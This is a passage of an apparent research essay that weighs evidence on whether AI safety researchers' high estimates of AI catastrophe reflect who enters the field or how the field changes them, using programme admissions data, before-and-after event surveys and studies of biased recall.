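In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students play a prisoner's dilemma for small sums. In this game each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect. Economics majors defected in 60% of their choices and other students in 39%. Frank and colleagues also compared students in different years. Among those who had no chance to promise cooperation, economics majors defected 74% of the time in the first two years of study and 70% later, compared with 54% and 40% for other students. The smaller difference among economics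 majors could be an effect of training, but it could also arise if the more cooperative students dropped economics.

In their last test, Frank and colleagues took a baseline in September, asking students in two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class how likely they would be to report a billing error in their favour and to return a lost envelope containing $100. They asked again in December. Answers most often became less honest in the economics class whose lecturer emphasised the prisoner's dilemma, and least often in astronomy. The two economics classes had almost identical averages in September. But Frank and colleagues reported only the number of students whose answers became less honest, not how much the answers changed, so the result could reflect many tiny shifts.

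*Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) uses records of real donations by University of Washington students. Each quarter between 1999 and 2002, the university asked students registering online for classes whether they wanted to give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now, which lobbied on tuition and financial aid. The anonymous records covered 8,743 students and showed each student's gifts, major and economics classes, so Bauman and Rose could compare the same person's giving before and after a class. In a typical quarter, about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors (Bauman, 2011, *The Dismal Education*). For Affordable Tuition Now, the shares were 10% and almost 15%.

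Economics classes had no significant effect on later giving by economics majors, who were apparently less generous from the start, but students who took economics and majored in something else gave less afterwards. Similarly, AI safety courses could leave future researchers' p(doom) unchanged because they already worry, but raise it among people who go on to other careers. A survey of only those who entered the field would miss the second effect.

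The baseline may still have come too late, because other research Bauman mentions suggests that economics lessons before university also reduce giving. Some of the apparent selection could therefore be an effect of earlier training. Readers also objected that a student who stops giving to WashPIRG may have changed her mind about the group without becoming more selfish. In his replies in *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here*, Bauman accepts that this is possible for WashPIRG but considers it less likely for the tuition group, which worked for students' benefit. Asking people directly for their p(doom) avoids having to infer their views from donations, but the baseline could still come too late.

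More recent evidence for a training effect is mixed. Girardi (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, describes a study of 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who answered questions and played games for real money at the start and end of a semester. At the start, students taking intermediate microeconomics were much more favourable to markets and slightly less generous than those taking a nutrition course. Over the semester, the two groups changed by similar amounts on almost everything except immigration policy.

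Training may have more influence on beliefs than on preferences. *Economics students* (Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde, 2021) surveyed 600 students in Granada. Economics and business students cared less than others about people poorer than themselves, and the difference was already there in the first year. They were also more likely than others to believe that higher unemployment benefits discourage work, but only after the first year. Since p(doom) is a belief, a course might change it even if courses rarely change how generous people are. But Espín and colleagues compared different students at one time, and only about 60 of the economics and business students were in their first year. Dropouts or differences between cohorts could have produced the same pattern.

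### What AI safety programmes record

In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, a fellowship that pairs researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants, and only two had published the response rate of the survey behind their claims. According to the audit, each programme could assemble a comparison group, because all 17 score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. The audit prompted ML4Good, another training programme, to publish its own impact assessment. This also lacked a comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

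Most programmes that track their participants look at careers. For its 2022 course on AI alignment, BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers. From the application forms, it estimated that 18 of the 342 (5%) already worked on AI safety. In 2024 it searched for participants online, surveyed them, and counted 123 who worked on it roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, although 123 of 342 is 36%. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had written on their forms that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot believes that most of the other 20 would be doing something else if they hadn't taken the course.

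The forms show that about four-fifths of the newcomers wanted to join before the course began, so they were useful even without a question about risk. They can't show whether anyone's p(doom) changed. BlueDot also didn't report how many of the 108 applicants without an offer entered the field anyway.

MATS keeps much more detailed records. MATS (2026) analysed about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort, which led to about 120 offers. Applicants described their background, motivation and previous involvement in AI safety. MATS used this information to study who gets selected and, for earlier cohorts, how mentors later rated the fellows. If the records included p(doom), they would allow a detailed study of it.

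Apart Research, which runs short research events called Alignment Jams, may have data closer to what is needed. A commenter on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* offered to share several of Apart's surveys privately, including one on attitudes to AI safety before and after each of the first two events and a separate one on p(doom). The commenter doesn't specify whether the before-and-after surveys asked for probabilities. Either way, they would cover only attendees, not people who weren't admitted or never applied.

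The organiser of a summer fellowship on existential risk at the University of Chicago reported that fellows who had not known about such risks before came to see the work as dramatically more important. A programme has the most room to change the views of people like these. But without a comparison group, we can't tell how much their views would have changed anyway, and the organiser reported how important fellows thought the work was, not how probable they thought the risks were.

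No AI safety programme appears to have published its applicants' p(doom). Some may ask for it without saying so.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

If a programme did record p(doom), researchers could follow all its applicants and estimate entry selection among people who come through such programmes. Measuring the programme's effect is harder because selectors choose whom to admit, and they may prefer applicants who are more worried or whose worry is growing.

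The audit's author recommends regression discontinuity, which relies on applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff being nearly alike. Researchers start by subtracting the cutoff from everyone's score, so that the cutoff is at zero. They keep the applicants within a chosen distance of zero and ask all of them for their p(doom) at a fixed time after the decision, perhaps 18 months. They then fit one line to the answers of people below the cutoff and another to the answers of people above it. The effect of admission is the gap between the lines where they meet the cutoff:

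effect at the cutoff = upper line's p(doom) at zero − lower line's p(doom) at zero

Suppose that p(doom) rises by half a percentage point with each point of an applicant's score, because better-informed applicants are more worried. The line fitted to applicants below the cutoff reaches 22% at the cutoff, and the line fitted to those above it starts at 26%, so admission raised p(doom) by 4 percentage points. If scores were evenly spread, a researcher who averaged everyone within ten points of the cutoff would find 19.5% below it and 28.5% above it. She would report an effect of 9 percentage points, 5 of which come from the slope.

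Regression discontinuity assumes that nothing except admission changes abruptly at the cutoff. Recording p(doom) on the application form is a good check, because baseline estimates should not jump at the cutoff. If they do, selectors may have moved worried applicants above it. ML4Good's selectors sometimes admit everyone who passes a fixed standard, and the method works equally well with a non-arbitrary cutoff like that.

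The result applies only to people near the cutoff. Some readers of the audit objected that a few outstanding participants account for most of a programme's impact, and that those people are never near the cutoff. This is a serious problem for a study of careers but matters less for p(doom), because no single person's estimate can dominate an average. The strongest applicants might still react differently from marginal ones.

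Comparing applicants who narrowly get a place with those who narrowly miss one also accounts for estimates that were already rising at entry, since these should be equally common in both groups. But it can't measure the effect of spending years in the field after the programme ends.

### Fitting the method to real admissions

For its technical research track, MATS combined scores for research skills (50%), technical ability (35%) and soft skills (15%), and advanced roughly the top 600 applicants. Mentors then reviewed and ranked those who had applied to work with them. They almost never ranked applicants from the bottom tenths of this group, so people just above the cutoff were hardly more likely to become fellows than people just below it, and comparing them would reveal little about MATS's effect. It would be better to compare people who narrowly received an offer with those slightly lower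 in the same mentor's ranking, including the 63 or so on the waiting list.

Small cohorts are a bigger obstacle. Suppose applicants' later estimates vary as much as those at the Summit on Existential Security, with a standard deviation of 24 points. If scores are evenly spread near the cutoff, a margin of error of 5 points either way requires about 700 people on each side. If baselines were recorded and had a correlation of 0.8 with later estimates, adjusting for them would remove 64% of the variance and cut the requirement to about 250 people on each side, which is still twice as many as MATS admitted.

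Researchers would therefore have to pool several programmes, or several rounds of one. They could set every programme's cutoff to zero, put the scores on a common scale and compare applicants only within the same programme and round. The pooled result would average effects that may be quite different, such as those of a weekly discussion group and a full-time fellowship.

Rejected applicants also find other ways in. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. Suppose that attending any programme raises p(doom) by 5 points, and that 90% of people just above one programme's cutoff attend a programme within 18 months, compared with 40% of those just below. The gap at the cutoff would then be

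5 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 2.5 points

Dividing the gap by the difference in attendance recovers the 5 points if the programmes have similar effects. It also doubles the margin of error, so keeping that margin at 5 points would take four times as many people, about 1,000 on each side. Researchers would need to ask everyone which programmes they had attended.

The audit's author hoped to avoid surveys, because application scores already exist and anyone can look up careers on LinkedIn. But p(doom) can't be looked up, and rejected applicants have little reason to answer a programme's questions. One reader suggested paying them $50 each, which would cost $100,000 for 2,000 applicants. That is small compared with the $70 million or more that the audit says funders have put into these programmes. The programmes would also need past applicants' permission, or another legal basis, to use their scores for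 this purpose.

### Admission by lottery

A lottery among equally good applicants would be a cleaner test. Researchers wouldn't have to estimate slopes, so they could get the same precision with about a quarter as many people, or around 65 in each group with the baselines described above. One reader of the audit proposed that MATS randomise a single round among its best applicants and compare the winners and losers over the following years.

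A MATS staff member replied that this would do the programme too much harm. He expects AI to reach human-level general intelligence within a few years, so he considers every cohort important, and even slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time. Those mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept anyone else. He added that MATS's most important results, such as new research organisations, take 6–18 months to appear, so an answer would be slow to come.

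Readers also disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair. One thought it would be if the programme announced it in advance, because rankings among good applicants were mostly noise. Another felt that the top applicant shouldn't miss a place because of a draw. MATS's data give some support to the first view. In three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of their fellows. But those figures come only from people who got in, and applications may be better at separating strong applicants from weak ones.

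The delay is less of a problem for p(doom), which researchers can measure on the last day of a programme. Mentors' preferences are a harder problem. A mentor could name two applicants she would be equally happy to take and let MATS choose one at random. But MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, so the random choice would often determine a mentor's only fellow. If a third of the mentors agreed, two rounds would supply about 65 pairs, which would be just enough if few of the applicants not chosen joined other programmes.

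Programmes with more applicants per place may find a lottery easier. A rejected applicant, commenting on a call for applications from ERA (2025), a research fellowship in Cambridge, mentioned over 3,000 applications for 30 places. Selectors who turn away 99% of applicants must choose among many whom they can barely tell apart. The audit's author argued that if time is short, programmes should prefer regression discontinuity, since it doesn't change who gets in. That answers MATS's objection well, but the method needs so much data that many programmes would have to work together.

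Programmes could also randomise what they teach. In one laboratory experiment, economists randomly assigned people short economics lessons, and a lesson built on self-interest made their behaviour more self-interested in several games. Without denying anyone a place, an AI safety course could randomly assign half its participants to read the arguments for catastrophic risk in the first week and the other half to read them later, and ask everyone for their p(doom) in between. The comparison would measure the effect of the readings, but not of colleagues or a career in the field.

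### Applicants who are already persuaded

An application form records a true baseline only if applicants haven't yet absorbed the field's views, and many have. A quarter of MATS applicants had applied before, and others had references from people at AI safety organisations, which predicted selection better than any other type of reference. A study that first measured p(doom) at application would attribute the effects of years of earlier reading and conversation to selection at entry. Bauman and Rose's data may have the same problem with economics lessons at school.

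Introductory courses and student groups reach people earlier than selective research fellowships do, so their application forms would be a better place to ask about p(doom) for the first time. The *AI Safety Fellowship Application*, for example, is for students who want to join a weekly discussion group, and asks about their degree and technical experience. Adding "When did you first read about risks from AI?" would help researchers separate newcomers from people who had followed the subject for years.

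If MATS asked for p(doom) every round, returning applicants would give two estimates from before they joined, which would show whether their p(doom) was already rising. They wouldn't be typical applicants, since mentors ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-time applicants.

### Answers written for selectors

Applicants may also give the number they think selectors want. MATS scores them on "ToC alignment", which seems to mean how well their theory of change (their account of how their work will do good) fits the programme's aims. MATS considers this score an effective screen but warns against trusting it blindly. Applicants who expect to be judged this way have a reason to sound worried, but one who privately thinks catastrophe is almost certain may write 50% to seem reasonable. Some applicants also appear to use AI to write their answers, so the estimate might not be their own.

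Suppose people who later join the field put the risk at 20% on average when they apply, but report 26% on their applications and later give an honest 30%. A panel would show a rise of 4 points instead of 10, and would overstate entry selection by 6 points. Regression discontinuity is less vulnerable to this bias, because applicants on both sides of the cutoff had the same reason to exaggerate. The exaggeration would still make baselines worse predictors of later answers, so researchers would need more participants.

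Programmes could reduce the problem by asking for p(doom) in a separate survey, after people have applied but before they hear the decision, and promising that selectors won't see the answers. A programme could also randomly assign half its applicants to answer the question on the application form and the other half to answer it in the separate survey. If the two groups respond at similar rates, the difference between their average answers would show how much applicants adjust their answers for selectors.

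## Before-and-after surveys at talks, interviews and debates

Following applicants into the field takes years, but researchers can study talks, interviews and debates much faster. They ask people for their AI risk estimates, expose them to the arguments, and ask again an hour or a few months later. These studies measure within-person change directly, although most participants never go on to work in AI safety.

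### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Attendees could fill in the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

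Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. These people's mean estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median seems to have risen much further, from 50% to 70%, but the mean is the better guide because attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median of such answers usually moves by a whole range or not at all.

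Most people (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. McNemar's statistic for that imbalance is 23² / 35 = 15.1, so careless answers are unlikely to explain it. The 40 people who answered only beforehand are a bigger worry, since some may have left early because the talk didn't impress them. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered beforehand was about 4 points instead of 6. Their estimates would have to have fallen by 14 points on average to cancel the rise, which seems unlikely after an hour.

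### A 34-point head start

The AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard audience started about 34 points higher and rose about 6 more during the evening, leaving a gap of 41 points. About five-sixths of that gap existed before Soares began to speak. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to be worried already, so most of the gap probably reflects who attended.

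The two numbers still don't measure entry selection and within-person change, because the surveys used different wording and were more than two years apart, during which AI progressed rapidly. AI researchers are also the wrong comparison population, since half of the matched attendees worked outside academia and another 15% were retired. Measuring selection into this audience would require answers from people who received the same publicity but did not attend.

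Another question shows how much the comparison population matters. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In polls with identical wording, 70% of US voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, so the attendees started 23 points above voters and about 53 points above students. Agreement rose by only 3 of a possible 7 points during the event, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

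The 50.5% figure was not a true baseline either. Of the 89 people, 73 said they had already heard or read at least a moderate amount about the arguments, which may have raised their estimates long before the event.

### Newcomers moved most

Kestin and Soares also asked how familiar people had been with the arguments before that day.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
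|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the arguments, and raised their estimate. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people who each chose roughly the next range down, so it could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing.

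The evidence for the overall gradient is much stronger than the evidence for the result for experts, and the gradient is what one would expect if arguments change people's minds mainly on first hearing. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People whom the talk had just persuaded may have felt that they had known less beforehand than equally informed people whom it had not. That would produce some of the gradient even if familiarity made no difference.

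Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who hardly knew them. If years of reading about AI risk steadily raised p(doom), the well-read attendees should have started higher. However, everyone in the room had chosen to come, and this selection could hide a real effect of reading. People who had read little about AI risk may have come only if they were unusually worried, while well-read people may have come out of professional interest or to argue.

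### Social pressure and the missing control group

News about AI hardly changes in an hour, so this study needs a comparison group less than a panel does. It still needs one to show how much people's answers change after any talk, or when they answer the same question twice. The organisers could have given the survey to the audience of another science talk, or randomly assigned some attendees to hear a different speaker first. Field's small experiment, which included a control passage, found no significant effect of reading about the dangers of advanced technology.

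People who have just listened to a persuasive speaker may also feel they ought to report a higher number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and point out that anonymous answers reduce the pressure without removing it. People who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as evidence of real changes of mind. But the correlation was weak (0.29), and someone who wanted to please the speaker might well have raised both answers. Social pressure could also explain the gradient, because people with settled views are harder to pressure.

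Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in showing that such events persuade people. Kestin moderated the event. Their involvement doesn't make the counts wrong, and they did report that no expert moved up. But they chose which results to emphasise, and the abstract gives the median of 70% before any mean. An independent researcher could run the same survey at talks by several speakers, including sceptics. If audiences always moved towards the speaker's view, a shift over one evening would be little evidence about AI risk in particular.

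The survey can't show whether the change lasted. Kestin and Soares collected no names or addresses, so they have no obvious way to ask the same people again.

### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who works on introducing AI researchers to the alignment problem, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40–60 minutes each, presented some arguments for worrying about advanced AI, and discussed their reactions. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work.

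The 95% response rate is far higher than that of any of the panels of AI experts, so attrition can't explain much of this result. If the percentages refer to the 82 who replied, about 42 people reported a lasting effect. Even if everyone else had said no, 43% of all the interviewees would have reported one.

Gates asked a yes-or-no question, so the answers don't show how much anyone's beliefs changed, or in which direction. A researcher who came away thinking the arguments were weaker than she had assumed could also have said yes. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* illustrates how much a yes-or-no question can miss. In it, scholars who had run joint studies with their intellectual opponents described whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a shift and 24% reported none, but 41% said it was complicated.

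At the time of the interviews, Gates asked some interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything. Those who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (correlation 0.49, among 50 people). This suggests that some changes from a single conversation last for half a year. But Gates had also made the arguments, so yes was the polite answer, and the same agreeable people may have said yes both times.

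Intentions predicted later behaviour poorly. None of the people who reported doing something new at work had said in the interview that they were interested in working on alignment. The new actions may have been as small as reading a paper, so they are weak evidence about who enters the field.

A similar study could ask researchers for their p(doom) before the interview, straight afterwards and six months later. A random half of the researchers should be interviewed about some other topic, and a colleague who hadn't conducted the interviews should send the last survey.

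### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to persuade one another in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts), according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then debated their forecasts with others of their own type, and then joined mixed groups. The institute awarded prizes for good written arguments. Since nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, it also rewarded people for predicting one another's answers.

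During the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 halved to 3%. The superforecasters' estimate was much lower, and it fell slightly rather than rising towards the experts'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

The experts' estimate halved, but the sceptics may not have caused the drop. Only about 30 AI experts gave final forecasts, and a median from so few people can move a long way when a handful change their answers or drop out. One participant complained that discussion within the teams declined over the months. The institute also did not follow similar experts who stayed out of the tournament for comparison.

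The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so neither group had a better record that should have persuaded the other to defer.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants in the tournament had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough time to absorb them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up designed partly to test this. It was published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

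For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI debated online and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also read recommended material on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

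| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Median before | Median after | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 28.4% | 23.8% | 25% | 20% | 0 | 6 |
| Sceptics | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5 | 4 |

The last two columns leave out a sceptic whose estimate rose only because they corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so their estimates showed no clear direction. All six concerned participants who changed their estimates lowered them, which would happen about 1.6% of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely.

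Much of that fall seems to have come from outside the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had become more hopeful about how governments and the public would respond to the danger. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as a catastrophe, so this person's lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean they were less worried. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason. A comparison group of equally worried people who read the same news but took no part would have shown how much the debate contributed.

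Both sides understood each other well by the end. In a closing survey, each side listed the best arguments for the opposing view in much the same terms as that view's supporters. This counts against the idea that sceptics would become worried if they understood the case for concern. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suspected that AI safety researchers would find it harder than superforecasters to change their minds, because so much of their sense of meaning and status depends on the danger being real. The concerned group actually moved further, although the news may have been the reason.

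### People chosen for their views

We can't learn anything about entry selection from the gap of 25 percentage points between the groups' first medians, because it results from how Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants. They picked sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament, and concerned people whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. They excluded anyone in between, though undecided people may be the easiest to persuade.

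The sceptics had also already taken part in a tournament in which experts tried to convince them. Anyone whose estimate had risen above 1% as a result could not join the second project, so its sceptics were people the arguments had already failed to persuade. Open Philanthropy staff and others recommended the concerned participants, partly for their ability to present their side, and these participants had probably heard most of the objections before. Two such groups could argue for eight weeks without changing their estimates, even if the same arguments had a large effect on newcomers like those at Harvard.

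Regression to the mean is less of a problem than it might seem. Rosenberg and colleagues selected the sceptics by their tournament forecasts, then took new forecasts as the starting point, so most of any drift back towards the middle should have happened before the project began. They chose the concerned group by reputation rather than by their forecasts, and one member gave a forecast of only 4%.

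A sceptic's low starting estimate also limits how far she can expect it to move. If she says 0.1% and her estimates are consistent, she can't see more than a 10% chance of later saying 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Most sceptics should therefore expect to finish even a good debate close to where they started. A study with 11 sceptics might well not include the one in ten whom the evidence would persuade.

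### A conference with a comparison group

Unlike these studies, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) also followed similar people who missed the event, an effective altruism conference in Melbourne in September 2023. They surveyed attendees in the weeks before the conference and again about six months after it. Over a similar period, they asked the same questions of people who hadn't attended, mostly from the movement's Australian mailing list. In all, 78 people completed both surveys, and about 42% of those who answered the first did not answer the second.

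Fodor and Tidmarsh asked attendees and non-attendees how much priority the movement should give to AI risk, on a scale from 0 to 4. The change in answers did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the same was true of every other measure except donations. Non-attendees reported giving much less in the second survey, probably because some of them donate once a year, at the end of Australia's tax year in June.

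As at Harvard, attendees differed from non-attendees before the event. They had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for non-attendees, and had applied for more jobs and grants in it. The two groups did not differ significantly in the priority they gave to AI. Comparing changes instead of levels removes fixed differences between the groups, but attendees may have changed differently even without the conference. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect that attendees included more students, whose views and plans may change faster than those of settled professionals.

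Fodor and Tidmarsh found no change in views about AI, but their study was too small to reliably detect a modest one. A commenter calculated that a study of this size would have only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on such a scale, which would result if, for example, a fifth of people moved up one step. An 80% chance would require about 200 people in each group. Among the 184 people linked in the Effective Altruism Survey, a net 16% came to rate AI as a top or near-top priority over a year and a half. Fodor and Tidmarsh could easily have missed a shift that large. Also, people who already gave AI the highest rating could not go up, and many attendees had presumably heard the arguments long before.

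Still, a weekend conference is unlikely to transform most attendees' views, given that 20 measures barely moved. It may transform a few, but a survey that reached about 15% of attendees would probably include only one or two of them.

### From one evening to a career

It would be wrong to multiply the Harvard result by the number of talks an AI safety researcher hears. Suppose that each talk raises her estimate by d points, and that a fraction k of the accumulated rise fades before the next one. Her estimate will stop climbing once the amount that fades equals the amount each talk adds. Measured just after a talk, the total rise will then be

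long-run rise = d / k

If each talk raises p(doom) by 6 points, the average at Harvard, the total rise levels off at 12 points if half of it fades between talks, and at 30 points if a fifth does. With the 3-point rise found among people who already knew a great deal, the totals are 6 and 15 points. We can't tell from these studies which figure is closest, because nobody has measured how quickly a change in p(doom) fades. Kestin and Soares measured the size of the change but didn't follow people up, and Gates followed people up but didn't measure the size of the change.

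Working in a field also differs from attending a series of talks in how long it lasts and whom a person spends that time with. The typical sceptic in the 2023 debate spent 80 hours on it, much of that time facing people who disagreed. An AI safety researcher spends thousands of hours among people who mostly agree with her, and her friendships and salary may come to depend on the work. This may matter, since participants in the debate expected changes in their peers' estimates to be among the developments that would most change their own. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted peer's change of mind signals new evidence, but they could not rule out a wish to fit in. Either way, a sceptic who debates for eight weeks and then returns to sceptical friends gets little of the peer influence that a safety researcher gets.

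Short exposure may matter more before people join the field. If a talk raises a newcomer's estimate by 12 points and she then applies to a fellowship, her application form will record the higher figure as her baseline. Surveys before and after introductory talks could detect such changes if organisers asked attendees for permission to contact them again and later checked which of them went on to work in AI safety.

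## Recovering earlier estimates from memory and public statements

Most people who work on AI safety joined the field before anyone recorded their p(doom). New surveys of applicants can't recover those earlier estimates, but researchers can ask people already in the field what they used to think, or look up what they said at the time. Nearly everyone can give a remembered estimate, which may be wrong, but far fewer left a dated statement.

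### Recalled and recorded political attitudes

Psychologists have tested such memories by asking people to recall political opinions they had already put on record. George Goethals and Richard Reckman did this in a 1973 experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. High-school students first gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. One to two weeks later, they discussed busing in groups of three who all supported it or all opposed it. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, kept arguing the other side with prepared arguments. Opponents of busing became much less opposed, and most supporters switched sides.

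Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers. Students in a control group remembered accurately. Those who had been through the discussion remembered their original opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. The former supporters recalled being more opposed to busing than the original opponents did. None of the students said the discussion had changed their mind.

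If AI safety researchers' memories work like this, a survey that asked for their old p(doom) would show that hardly anyone had changed their estimate. The students may be an extreme case, since some of them probably cared little about busing. A researcher who gave up another career because of AI risk has more reason to remember what she thought, but she has to remember it for years instead of two weeks.

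Gregory Markus (1986) tested how well people remembered their political views after nine years. He used a study that interviewed 1,669 seniors from 97 American high schools, along with their parents, in 1965 and returned to both generations in 1973 and 1982. In 1982 the interviewers also asked people to recall their 1973 positions on issues such as women's equality and government help for minorities. Their recollections of these positions followed their 1982 views much more closely than their 1973 answers. They more accurately recalled where they had placed themselves between liberal and conservative, perhaps because people use those labels for themselves. Someone who has long called herself a "doomer" or a sceptic may likewise remember that label better than the probability estimate she gave.

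Recalled perceptions of COVID-19 risk are a closer parallel to p(doom). In late 2022, Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023), in *Historical Narratives about the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased*, resurveyed 1,644 German adults who had rated their risk in the first year of the pandemic. The likelihood of infection that people remembered perceiving was strongly related to their current rating (a regression coefficient of 0.74) but not significantly related to their original one (0.16). Vaccinated people remembered an average rating of 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with an original average of 3.7. Unvaccinated people tended to remember lower ratings than they had given. In both groups, the error was larger among people who considered their vaccination status important to their identity.

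Working on AI safety can also become part of someone's identity. If people in the field overstate their past worry and sceptical outsiders understate theirs, comparing the two groups' recollections will exaggerate entry selection. People also misremember on less divisive subjects. In *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a study of working from home, people whose ratings had changed usually recalled a score closer to their current one than to the original.

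### A present view and a theory of change

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people often can't retrieve an old attitude directly, so they start from their current one and ask whether they are likely to have changed. Their answer depends on an implicit theory of how people like them develop. Someone who sees no reason for a change will assume she has always thought as she does now, while someone who believes an experience transformed her will infer that she used to think something quite different.

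The parents in Markus's study fit this account. They remembered their political views as more stable than their children remembered theirs, in line with the common belief that older people seldom change their minds, but the parents' views had actually been less stable.

An experiment by Michael Conway and Ross in 1984 produced the opposite error. Students who wanted to improve their study skills rated those skills, then were randomly assigned to a course or a waiting list. Those who took the course later remembered their original skills as worse than they had reported, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course hadn't improved their grades, but they expected it to have helped, and remembering their original skills as worse made it seem that it had.

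A simple formula combines real memory with such a theory. Let w be the weight that a person's actual past estimate has in her recollection, between 0 and 1. Then

recalled baseline = w × actual baseline + (1 − w) × (current estimate − assumed change)

Subtracting both sides from the current estimate gives

recalled change = w × actual change + (1 − w) × assumed change

When w is close to 0, the researcher learns almost nothing about how much members changed, only how much they believe people like them change. In the first invented example, the estimates of members who stayed rose from 24% to 30%, and those of outsiders rose from 5% to 8%. Suppose w is 0.2, and researchers know the outsiders' figures from old surveys but must ask members to recall theirs.

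| How members think they changed | Members' baseline | Selection | Excess change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers, no recall needed | 24% | 19 points | 3 points |
| "I have always thought this" | 28.8% | 23.8 points | −1.8 points |
| "The field raised my estimate by 20 points" | 12.8% | 7.8 points | 14.2 points |

The same people with the same history could therefore appear either to have been selected almost entirely for their views or to have become worried mostly while working in the field. Selection here includes both who enters the field and who stays, because people who left are missing from the sample.

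It is hard to know which error would be more common. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* distinguishes consistency bias, which makes memories of the past fit current attitudes, from self-enhancing bias, which makes them flatter the present self. Self-enhancing bias could raise or lower the estimates that AI safety researchers remember. A researcher proud of having seen the danger early would remember a high estimate, while one proud of having changed their mind in response to arguments might remember a low one.

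The audience may also affect how people describe their past. In a chapter of Schwarz and Sudman's *Autobiographical Memory and the Validity of Retrospective Reports* (1994), Diane Holmberg and John Holmes compared the stories that couples told about their courtship and wedding in two interviews two years apart. Among husbands whose marriages had got worse, negative emotions rose from 27% to 35% of the emotions in the story. Among husbands in stable marriages, they fell from 28% to 18%. Wives showed no significant difference. Holmberg and Holmes suspected that wives were holding back, because both partners told the story together in front of an interviewer. An AI safety researcher who explains on a podcast how she came to worry also has an audience whose opinion matters to her.

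### Asking people what convinced them

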